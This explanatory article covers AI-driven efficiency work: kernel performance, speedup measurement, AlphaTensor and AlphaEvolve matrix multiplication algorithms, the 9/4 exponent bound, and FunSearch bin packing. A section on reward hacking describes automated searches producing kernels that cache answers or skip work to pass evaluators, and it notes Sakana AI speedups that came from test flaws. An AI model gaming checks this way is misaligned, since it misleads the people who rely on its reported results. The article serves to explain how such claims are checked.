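# Early cases of AI systems making AI training and inference more efficient

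## Kernels, schedulers and how a speedup is measured

Building and running AI models takes a lot of computing, and since 2022 researchers have used AI systems to reduce it. Some of these systems have found ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. Others have produced better rules for assigning jobs to the machines in a data center, or rewritten the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Most of the reported gains come from the companies that built the systems, which state them in different units, such as a percentage of a data center's capacity or a ratio for a single operation. One company, Sakana AI of Tokyo, announced large speedups that turned out to come from flaws in its tests. Comparing these claims requires knowing roughly what takes up an AI chip's time and how engineers measure savings.

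### Training, inference and the chips

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. The model processes a batch of examples, the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. It continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and because users are waiting for answers, latency (the delay before an answer) becomes a concern, as Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* notes.

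Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the results. If the first matrix has M rows and K columns and the second has K rows and N columns, the product takes M × N × K multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2 × M × N × K operations in all.

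A GPU (graphics processing unit) does this quickly because it contains many processors working at the same time. The A100, a GPU from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 108 of them, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*. It also has 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 40-megabyte cache, a much smaller and faster memory on the chip. Google's equivalent is the TPU (tensor processing unit). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory.

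A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or other AI chip. Experts have traditionally written kernels by hand. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this work scales badly because a kernel tuned for one chip and one workload often has to be redone for another.

### Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

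Before a processor can multiply two numbers, the chip has to fetch them from memory, and afterwards it has to store the result. The chip can usually do arithmetic on one block of data while it fetches another. So the shortest possible time for an operation is whichever of these is longer:

- arithmetic time, the number of operations divided by the chip's peak rate;
- transfer time, the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth.

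According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, the H100, the NVIDIA GPU that followed the A100, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its main memory delivers only 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The chip therefore has to do nearly 300 operations for each byte it moves, or its arithmetic units will sit idle part of the time.

Many common operations fall far short of that. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero. Applying it to a billion 32-bit numbers on an H100 means reading 4 gigabytes and writing 4 gigabytes, which takes about 2.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.015 milliseconds at the chip's peak 32-bit rate, so a kernel with faster arithmetic would save almost no time. Fusion, which combines ReLU with the operation before it in a single kernel, does help because the intermediate numbers no longer travel to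 main memory and back.

Even matrix multiplication can run into this limit. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of a neural network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. With 512 examples in the batch, the layer performs 315 operations per byte, and the speed of arithmetic is the limit on the older V100 GPU. With one example, it performs one operation per byte, because the chip still loads all the weights but uses each only once. Inference for a handful of users is similar to the single-example case. The TPU chapter gives the example of a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each and spread over 32 TPUs. Every chip must read 12.5 gigabytes of weights at each step of generating text, which takes about 10 milliseconds even if the step needs little arithmetic.

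Kernel writers limit memory traffic by tiling, which splits a large matrix multiplication into blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, so each number is used many times per load. Larger tiles allow more reuse but leave fewer tiles to divide among the processors, and NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an example of how this can slow a multiplication down. On an A100, a product with 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns divides into 108 tiles of 256 by 128, one for each processor. Adding eight columns raises the count to 117. The extra nine tiles run in a second round while 99 processors sit idle, so the multiplication takes roughly twice as long. A speedup at one matrix size can therefore disappear at a slightly different one.

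### Where the savings can come from

Efficiency gains can also come from outside the kernel. The algorithm determines how many operations a task needs. The compiler translates a program into instructions for the chip and can fuse or reorder operations as it does so. The scheduler assigns jobs to machines across a data center, and a better one leaves less capacity unused, even if no single job runs faster. A better chip design does the same work with less silicon or less power, but only in chips that have not yet gone into production. The training recipe (the model's architecture, the data and the rule for adjusting the weights) determines how much computing it takes to reach a given quality.

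These levels interact, so an algorithm with fewer multiplications gains little where data transfer limits speed. Changes to the training recipe need a different kind of proof from the rest. A new kernel should give the same answers as the old one, up to rounding, but a new recipe produces a different model and so requires evidence that this model is as good.

### From one kernel to a whole training run

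A speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time for the same work. Reports often give it for a single operation. The end-to-end gain, the reduction in time or cost of a whole training run or serving system, is nearly always smaller. If an operation takes a fraction f of the total time, and its speedup is s, the speedup of the whole is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, the computer architect who presented the argument in 1967. The term 1 − f is the fraction of the original running time that the change does not affect, and f/s is the fraction that the faster part still takes.

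If a new kernel runs twice as fast as the old one and the operation takes 10% of a training run, then f is 0.1, s is 2, and the whole run speeds up by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05x. A run of 100 days would take 95. Even if the kernel took no time, the run would still last 90 days. A kernel that is only 1.05x faster, for an operation that takes 90% of the run, gives an overall speedup of about 1.045x, nearly as much as the twofold improvement did.

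So f matters as much as s, and published claims often omit it. It also has to be a share of time. NVIDIA estimates that the matrix multiplications in a language model's linear layers make up about 70% of the arithmetic in inference, and attention (the operation that relates each word of a text to the others) another 25%. Those are shares of arithmetic, and an operation that mostly moves data can take a lot of time while doing almost no arithmetic. The formula also assumes that the parts run one after another. If a chip was already doing the operation while it waited for data from other chips, speeding the operation up may not shorten the run at all.

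### The hardware lower bound

The two times described above also give a quick test of whether a claim is possible. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices takes 2 × 4096³, or about 1.37 × 10¹¹, operations. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 67 trillion operations a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the multiplication takes at least about 2 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so arithmetic sets the limit. How To Scale Your Model reports that H100s usually reach 80 to 85% of the claimed peak, so real kernels are somewhat slower.

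If somebody reports 0.5 milliseconds for this multiplication, the figure implies about 275 trillion operations a second, four times what the chip can do in 32-bit arithmetic. Perhaps the timing is wrong. Perhaps the program skipped some of the work, or did it at lower precision, where the chip is much faster:

| Number format | H100 peak rate (trillion operations a second) | Shortest time for the 4096 × 4096 product |
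|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 2.05 ms |
| TF32, 32-bit inputs rounded to fewer digits | about 495 | 0.28 ms |
| BF16, 16-bit | about 990 | 0.14 ms |
| FP8, 8-bit | about 1,980 | 0.07 ms |

The last three rates are half those on NVIDIA's specification sheet, because the printed figures apply only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros. Using the printed figures would make the lower bound too low by a factor of two.

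The only legitimate way to run in under 2 milliseconds is to use an algorithm that needs fewer operations. The best known, from 1969, replaces eight block multiplications with seven. Applied once, it would lower the limit to about 1.8 milliseconds, still far too high to explain a claim of 0.5.

### Baselines and correctness checks

A speedup is measured against an existing implementation, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Simon Boehm's worklog *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* begins with a naive kernel that takes about half a second to multiply matrices of 4092 by 4092 on an NVIDIA A6000. A kernel taking 10 milliseconds would be 50x faster than that one and could still be slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix kernels. Many of the later cases use PyTorch, the most common software framework for AI research,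 as the baseline. PyTorch can run a model operation by operation ("eager" mode) or through an optimizing compiler (torch.compile), which is usually harder to beat.

Strong baselines also differ from one another. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a tutorial for a newer generation of NVIDIA chips, builds a kernel that reaches 109.6% of the performance of cuBLAS. Kernels from CUTLASS, another NVIDIA library, reach 109.3%, so the tutorial's kernel is about 10% faster than cuBLAS but roughly level with CUTLASS. The tutorial also warns that timings depend on the values in the matrices, and it advises readers not to believe any matrix benchmark that doesn't specify them.

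The software company Red Hat published a fairly ordinary kernel benchmark, *From hand-tuned to generated*, in February 2026. Red Hat ran each kernel 25 times without counting the results, since first runs include compilation and other start-up costs, and then timed 100 repetitions. It also compared every output with that of a trusted implementation. Computers round after each addition, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can disagree slightly. Red Hat therefore accepted a difference of up to 1% of the correct value, plus 0.00001 for values close to zero, and 850 of its 852 tests passed.

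A one percent tolerance is reasonable for the 16-bit arithmetic that Red Hat was testing. On a 32-bit task, the same tolerance could let through a kernel that computes in 16 bits, where the H100's peak rate is about 15 times higher. The kernel would run faster, but a programmer could have gotten most of that speedup by changing a setting.

### Reward hacking

In most of the cases that follow, an automatic program called an evaluator runs each candidate, checks its output and gives it a score, which determines whether the candidate is kept. No person reviews every candidate. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. For example, if the evaluator always tests a multiplication program with the same input, the program can store the right answer and return it immediately. It then gets full marks for correctness and an excellent time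 without doing the multiplication.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. An automatic search may try thousands of programs and keep the one that scores highest, so if even one in a thousand happens to benefit from a flaw in the test, that program will tend to win. The hardware lower bound catches the crudest cases but works less well when the baseline is slow. If the old kernel took 10 milliseconds and the hardware limit is 2, a program that skips half the work and finishes in 4 looks like a plausible 2.5x speedup. Later tests of AI-written kernels revealed many more such faults, in the timing as well as the checking.

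### Automatic tuning before language models

Programs were optimizing kernels long before language models could write them. The simplest method is a heuristic, a rule that quickly gives a good but not necessarily the best choice; cuBLAS uses one to pick a tile size. An autotuner instead generates many variants of a kernel, times them on the chip and keeps the fastest. Compiler systems of the 2010s such as Halide and TVM did this over very large sets of variants. Because timing every variant is slow, TVM and others added learned cost models. These statistical models, trained on past timings, predict how long a variant will take, so that only the promising ones are tested. Superoptimization, an idea from the 1980s, searches sequences of machine instructions for the fastest one that computes the same function, but the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length that it has mostly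 suited short fragments of code. The weakness of autotuners, according to Yu and colleagues, is that people still have to design the set of variants by hand. A language model can propose changes outside that set.

It may not do better than the older methods, which have kept improving. NVIDIA now offers CompileIQ, a tool that uses a genetic search (repeated mutation, recombination and selection) over the compiler's internal settings, and reports that Meta gained up to 15% on some kernels with it. In Red Hat's benchmark, kernels from two language-model tools generally ran 20 to 50% behind the autotuned ones on matrix multiplication, although one of the tools had the best result on a different operation on one of the four GPUs. The language-model kernels had no tuning loop of their own, so the comparison may well understate what such a system could do. The most thorough autotuner in the test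 could take more than 15 minutes to tune a single kernel for one matrix size, and several hours for the full set.

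## AI-discovered matrix multiplication algorithms, 2022 to 2026

An autotuner changes the order and grouping of a kernel's steps but not the number of multiplications. A different algorithm can lower that number. The mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method, mentioned earlier, multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Since 2022, AI systems have found similar savings for other small sizes and improved the theoretical bounds for very large matrices.

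### Strassen's algorithm

Let the first matrix have the entries a₁₁ and a₁₂ in its top row and a₂₁ and a₂₂ in its bottom row, and label the second matrix b and the product c in the same way. Strassen's seven products are:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

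Sums of these give the four entries of the answer:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Expanding the brackets shows that the unwanted terms cancel. The method needs 18 additions and subtractions, compared with four in the textbook method, so it is not worth using when the matrix entries are single numbers.

However, the entries can themselves be matrices. Each of the seven products keeps the factor from the first matrix on the left, so the formulas still hold when every a and b is a block of numbers. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of the textbook method's 64. Each further doubling of the size multiplies the count by seven instead of eight. Multiplying two N by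 N matrices therefore takes about N^2.807 multiplications instead of N³, since 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

### Algorithms as tensor decompositions

Researchers describe such algorithms as arrays of numbers so that computers can search for them. For 4 by 4 matrices, they use a cube of 16 × 16 × 16 cells called the matrix multiplication tensor. One axis stands for the 16 entries of the first matrix, one for the entries of the second and one for the entries of the product. A cell holds 1 if its entry of the first matrix times its entry of the second is one of the terms added up to give its entry of the product, and 0 otherwise. In total, 64 cells hold a 1.

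Each multiplication in a Strassen-like algorithm takes a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum from the second, multiplies the two sums, and adds the result, again with weights, to some entries of the answer. Three lists of weights, u, v and w, completely describe each multiplication. Multiplying each number in u by each number in v and each in w fills a cube of the same size, called a rank-one tensor. In Strassen's m₁, all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1), because m₁ uses the first and last entries of both matrices and is added to the first and last entries of the answer. Of the eight nonzero cells in its cube, two are right (a₁₁b₁₁ belongs in c₁₁, and a₂₂b₂₂ in c₂₂) and the other six are errors that m₂ to m₇ have to cancel.

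An algorithm is correct if its rank-one tensors add up exactly to the matrix multiplication tensor, and it uses one multiplication per rank-one tensor. The smallest possible number of multiplications is the tensor rank. Finding the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The rank is unknown even for 3 by 3 matrix multiplication. The best known algorithm uses 23 multiplications, and *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that algorithms with whole-number weights need at least 22.

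### AlphaTensor

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned this search into a game for one player. Their system, AlphaTensor, builds on AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) had mastered chess and Go. The game goes as follows:

1. The starting position is the matrix multiplication tensor.
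2. At each move, the player chooses three lists of weights, usually whole numbers from −2 to 2, and the program subtracts the corresponding rank-one tensor from the position.
3. Each move costs one point.
4. If every cell reaches zero, the player has found a correct algorithm, with as many multiplications as there were moves. If the moves run out first, the player loses further points, based on an upper estimate of how many more moves the remaining tensor would need.

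Most positions of interest allow more than 10¹² moves, compared with hundreds in chess or Go, so the program cannot evaluate them all. Instead, a neural network takes the position as input, proposes a sample of moves and estimates the final score. A tree search then tries sequences of these moves before the program picks its next move. The search favors moves that might lead to a very good result over moves with a good average result, because only the best algorithm matters.

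The network learned from its own finished games and from 5 million artificial examples. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but building one from known pieces is easy, so the researchers added up random rank-one tensors and trained the network to recover them. They also let it play in about 100,000 coordinate systems, because a decomposition that is hard to find in one may be easy to find in another and can be converted back. Training took about a week, with 64 TPU cores updating the network and 1,600 programs playing games in parallel. According to Google DeepMind (2022), AlphaTensor started without any knowledge of existing algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's.

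The scoring leaves little room for reward hacking. Reaching the zero tensor proves that the algorithm is correct for every input, while testing a kernel checks only the inputs used in the test.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. The only numbers in that arithmetic are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 is 0, so errors that add up to an even number disappear. In ordinary arithmetic, those errors remain and make the answer wrong. AI models compute with fractional numbers, so they can't use the algorithm.

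In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not improve on the known count of 49 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices, although it found more than 14,000 essentially different algorithms with that count. It did lower the count from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix. Fawzi and colleagues combined its small algorithms to improve the record for more than 70 sizes with dimensions up to 12.

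### Versions tuned to particular chips

Fawzi and colleagues also searched for algorithms that run fast on specific hardware, NVIDIA's V100 GPU and Google's TPU v2. At the end of each successful game, the program compiled the algorithm, timed it on the target chip and subtracted the running time from the score. The task was to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, each split into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks. The new algorithm specified how to combine the blocks, and the chip's usual software multiplied them, so there was no recursion.

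The magazine ActuIA put the gains at 10 to 20% over the commonly used algorithms on the same chips. The baseline was strong (cuBLAS on the GPU), and Fawzi and colleagues reported the median of 200 runs. The new algorithms use 49 block multiplications, the same number as two levels of Strassen's method. Reducing the number from 64 to 49 would make matrix multiplication about 31% faster if nothing else took any time, so additions and memory traffic offset at least a third of the potential gain.

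The tuned algorithms were faster than Strassen's despite containing more additions, because the compiler could fuse those additions into fewer separate steps. Algorithms tuned for one chip did not do as well on the other. The speedups held for matrices larger than 8,192, but the comparison covered one operation at a time and did not measure how much a training run would gain. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM called the results more theoretical than practical at that point.

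### Other searches catch up

Some of the new records lasted only a few days. For 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor had found an algorithm with 96 multiplications. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, mathematicians in Linz, Austria, answered within a week with one that took 95. They then developed a search method, called a flip graph, that needs no neural network. It starts from a correct algorithm and looks for two rank-one tensors that share a list of weights. It rewrites the pair so that the sum stays the same:

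(u, v, w) + (u, v′, w′) = (u, v + v′, w) + (u, v′, w′ − w)

The algorithm is still correct after each step. After many random steps, two terms sometimes merge or one vanishes, which removes one multiplication from the algorithm. By early 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole had used a version of this method to reach 93 multiplications for 5 by 5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind had conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because the company could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication.

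### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

Google DeepMind's next attempt used AlphaEvolve, a general system in which language models rewrite programs, an evaluator scores them, and the next round starts from the better ones. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) asked the language models to improve a program that searches for matrix multiplication algorithms, rather than to write an algorithm directly.

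The starting program was a standard numerical method. It fixes the number of rank-one tensors, say 48, and fills their lists of weights with random numbers. Then it repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the tensors' sum and the matrix multiplication tensor. This method tends to get stuck or to end with weights that are only approximately right, such as 0.4987. The evaluator ran each rewritten program from many random starting points on several matrix sizes and rounded the weights to whole or half numbers. It scored each program by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

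Novikov and colleagues published a sequence of changes that took 15 rounds of rewriting. The final program adds random noise to the weights to escape dead ends, penalizes weights that are far from a whole or half number, and occasionally replaces weights with random values. It also starts from complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. For 4 by 4 matrices, the result was an algorithm with complex weights and 48 multiplications.

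The researchers tried 54 sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the evolved programs matched the best known count in 38 of them and improved it in 14, which leaves two where they fell short. The 14 improvements are:

| Sizes multiplied | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 2×4 by 4×7 | 46 | 45 |
| 2×4 by 4×8 | 52 | 51 |
| 2×5 by 5×6 | 48 | 47 |
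| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 75 | 74 |
| 3×5 by 5×6 | 70 | 68 |
| 3×5 by 5×7 | 82 | 80 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 |
| 4×4 by 4×7 | 87 | 85 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |

The reductions range from about 1.3 to 4.5%. One of them follows directly from the 4 by 4 result, since a 4 by 8 matrix is two 4 by 4 matrices side by side and 96 multiplications is twice 48. AlphaEvolve matched the flip-graph search's 93 multiplications for 5 by 5 matrices and the previous best of 23 for 3 by 3.

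### The first improvement in 56 years?

Novikov and colleagues presented the 48-multiplication algorithm as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting after 56 years. Readers soon pointed out that people had multiplied 4 by 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications since the 1960s. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, that rests on this identity:

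a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right side has three multiplications and the left side has two, but a₁a₂ involves only a row of the first matrix, so the program can compute it once and reuse it for every column of the second. The same goes for b₁b₂, which involves only a column of the second matrix. For 4 by 4 matrices this takes eight multiplications for the rows, eight for the columns and 32 for the rest, or 48 in total. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46, using division by 2.

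Neither method can be applied to blocks. Expanding the right side of Winograd's identity gives b₂a₂ where the left side has a₂b₂, and these are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices. The methods therefore can't be used recursively, and they save only a few multiplications of single numbers. This saves very little time on a chip where an addition takes about as long as a multiplication.

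So the claim holds for algorithms that work on blocks, the only kind that a tensor decomposition can describe. Novikov and colleagues say in a footnote that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but cannot be applied recursively. When the entries of two 4 by 4 matrices are numbers rather than blocks, Waksman's algorithm needs 46 multiplications, two fewer than AlphaEvolve's, and it is 55 years older.

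### Rational weights, accuracy and the search for 47

Davis also objected that the new algorithm might need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for matrices of real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. That would eliminate the gain for AI, which uses real numbers almost everywhere.

Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic solved this problem within weeks. The matrix multiplication tensor has symmetries, which are changes of coordinates that leave the tensor unchanged but turn one decomposition into another. They found a symmetry that turns AlphaEvolve's complex weights into ordinary fractions. Their version also takes 48 multiplications and works in any number system that allows division by 2, which includes the real numbers but not arithmetic modulo 2.

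In March 2026 the same researchers published a version with smaller rounding errors. Fast algorithms add and subtract entries before multiplying, so small results can be differences between large numbers, which rounding affects more. The new version's worst-case error grows roughly as the matrix size to the power 2.335, and in their tests it was more accurate than earlier fast algorithms of its kind. It needs somewhat more additions than the version with the fewest, according to the University of Lille's online catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*. The catalogue still lists 48 as the best known number of multiplications.

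Nobody has found an algorithm with 47 multiplications outside arithmetic modulo 2. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* includes the question in a collection of open problems for AI systems. Solvers must submit exact weights so that a program can check the answer without rounding. Epoch AI notes that few people believe 48 is the minimum, and that somebody might find a 47-multiplication algorithm by using more computing power, without new mathematical insight.

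Other work aims to reduce the number of additions. *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (Sidebottom, 2026) reduces a 23-multiplication algorithm for 3 by 3 matrices to 55 additions, one fewer than the previous record. Sidebottom used search tools that Anthropic's Claude models wrote under his direction.

### How much 48 saves

Going from 49 multiplications to 48 lowers the exponent from about 2.807 to 2.792. Since 4,096 is 4 to the sixth power, applying an algorithm for 4 by 4 matrices recursively six times reduces a 4,096 by 4,096 product to multiplications of single numbers. The textbook method takes 68.7 billion multiplications. Strassen's algorithm takes 49⁶, or 13.8 billion, and the new algorithm takes 48⁶, or 12.2 billion, about 12% fewer than Strassen's.

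That is the most favorable way to count. In practice, a program applies such an algorithm once or twice and then multiplies the remaining blocks with an ordinary kernel, because small blocks use the chip inefficiently. Applying the algorithm once saves 2% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method, and applying it twice saves 4%.

The count also omits additions. When the recursion continues down to single entries, the version in the Lille catalogue that needs the fewest operations takes about 7.4 × N^2.792 in total. A well-known form of Strassen's method, with 15 additions, takes about 6 × N^2.807. The Lille version therefore needs fewer operations only when N is above roughly one million. A matrix of that size would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per number, 25 times the main memory of an A100.

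In 2013 the Russian mathematician A. V. Smirnov found a way to multiply a 3 by 3 matrix by a 3 by 6 matrix with 40 multiplications. Combined with its rotated versions, this gives an exponent of about 2.774, which is lower than the exponent from any of AlphaEvolve's 14 improvements, including the 48-multiplication algorithm.

### Why AI training and inference do without them

Additions are a particular problem on AI chips because they move a lot of data for very little arithmetic. For two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices on an H100, one level of Strassen's method replaces eight products of 4,096 by 4,096 blocks with seven, but adds 18 block additions. In 16-bit arithmetic, the saved product would have taken about 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Each block addition reads two blocks and writes one, moving about 100 megabytes in all, which takes 0.03 milliseconds. If the additions run as separate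 kernels, they take 0.54 milliseconds in total, nearly four times as long as the saved product.

By the same calculation, Strassen's algorithm makes the whole multiplication roughly 6% faster in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, because skipping one product saves about 2 milliseconds and the extra additions take about 1.1. But developers train and run most large models at 16 bits or fewer, where multiplication takes little time relative to memory traffic. Fusing the additions into the multiplication kernels, as in AlphaTensor's tuned algorithms, recovers part of the loss but requires writing and maintaining a much more complicated kernel.

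Reducing the block multiplications from 49 to 48 worsens the trade-off between multiplications and additions. The Lille figure implies about 204 block additions and scalings per level, while two levels of Strassen's method need 165 in the form that uses fewer additions. Saving one block multiplication therefore takes about 39 more passes over memory.

Rounding is another obstacle. Sums of entries can be larger than the entries, and an 8-bit format has few digits to represent them. The matrices also have to be large in every dimension. When a model serves only a few users at a time, the chip spends most of its time loading weights, and doing fewer multiplications does not speed up the loading.

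There appears to be no documented case of a developer using AlphaTensor's or AlphaEvolve's multiplication algorithms to train or run a large model. Novikov and colleagues list four improvements AlphaEvolve made to Google's computing systems, and none uses the new algorithms. The improvement to matrix multiplication kernels changed how they split the work into tiles. Google would have had good reason to report using the 48-multiplication algorithm, so the algorithm's absence from the list is fairly good evidence that it wasn't worth using at the time.

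### The exponent falls to 9/4

Mathematicians also study how the number of operations grows for arbitrarily large matrices. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power of N that suffices to multiply two N×N matrices. It can't be below 2, because an algorithm has to produce N² numbers. Strassen's algorithm showed that ω is at most 2.807, and by 1990 others had reduced the bound to 2.3755. Over the next 35 years, the bound fell only to 2.371339.

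All of that later progress used the laser method. It starts with a tensor that takes little computation to evaluate and contains many overlapping matrix products, then discards parts of the tensor until the remaining products no longer overlap. Choosing what to discard is a large numerical optimization problem, and any valid solution proves a bound, even if it isn't the best one.

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reported in August 2026 that they had lowered the upper bound on the exponent by 0.000162, to 2.371177. They first rewrote the problem so that a GPU could solve it with the same gradient methods that train neural networks. This let them handle about 7 million parameters, up from about 25,000 in the previous record. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimization program, and each candidate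 version took about five hours to test on one GPU. The researchers' own program accounts for about 60% of the improvement and AlphaEvolve's changes for the rest. They checked the final solution in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

In early October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered the bound slightly again, to 2.37115924. Dupont and colleagues had written that a larger improvement would probably take new mathematical ideas. The same month, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics that included such an improvement, a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

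*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains what was new in OpenAI's proof. The laser method discards part of the tensor to separate products that share some of their variables. OpenAI's proof shows that many equal-sized products sharing one of their three sets of variables can instead be merged into one larger matrix product, with a loss that becomes negligible for large sizes. Li applies this step to a tensor that Strassen studied in the 1980s, and the bound from that tensor drops from 2.479 to 2.322, already below the record that had taken decades to reach. The full result uses tensors that describe polynomial multiplication.

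Outside mathematicians checked this claim unusually fast. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, published their own version of the proof on October 22 and extended it from complex numbers to every field (roughly, every number system with division). They also showed that the same ingredients cannot push the bound below 9/4. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, reached the same bound by replacing one of the original proof's main tools with a variant of a measure that Winograd and Don Coppersmith had introduced. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, there is also a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

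*Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (2026) presents a theoretical result, an algorithm for multiplying matrices whose entries are only true or false. Google's Gemini 4 agents developed the algorithm and the proofs, and the human authors chose the problem and verified the paper.

None of this makes a kernel faster, because the exponent omits the constant in front of the power of N. OpenAI's original proof doesn't construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs one with an exponent as close to 9/4 as desired, but calls it "galactic", meaning it is faster only at sizes nobody will ever use. If the constant were 1, an exponent of 2.25 would mean 512 times fewer operations than the textbook method for a 4096 by 4096 product. The constant in Pass's algorithm is so large that the textbook method is far faster at that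 size. Even with equal constants, the August improvement would reduce the work at that size by only a little over 0.1%.

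## Google's AI-evolved scheduling heuristic

An early version of AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines. The rule has run in Google's data centers since at least spring 2024, and Google reports an average gain of 0.7% of its computing capacity. It has not reported any savings from AlphaEvolve's multiplication algorithms. Both the rule and the 48-multiplication algorithm came from evolutionary program search, a loop of rewriting and scoring programs. Google DeepMind had already tried this method on a simpler packing problem in 2023.

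### FunSearch and bin packing

Bin packing is the task of fitting items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed before the next arrives. A data center faces a similar problem when it assigns arriving jobs to machines. The two most common bin-packing heuristics are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that can still take the item.

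In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used a system called FunSearch to look for better heuristics for packing items into bins. FunSearch changed only one function in the packing program. That function takes the item's size and the space left in each bin and gives every bin a score. The program puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

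The search started from best fit. Each prompt gave the language model two earlier versions of the function, the weaker one first, and the empty heading of a third version to complete. The system stored functions that ran correctly in a database split into several populations, called islands. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a top function from one of the surviving islands, so the search did not depend on a single line of ideas. Producing the results took about a million samples from Codey, a fast Google model for writing code.

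Romera-Paredes and colleagues counted how many more bins each heuristic used than a theoretical minimum:

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (250 items) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
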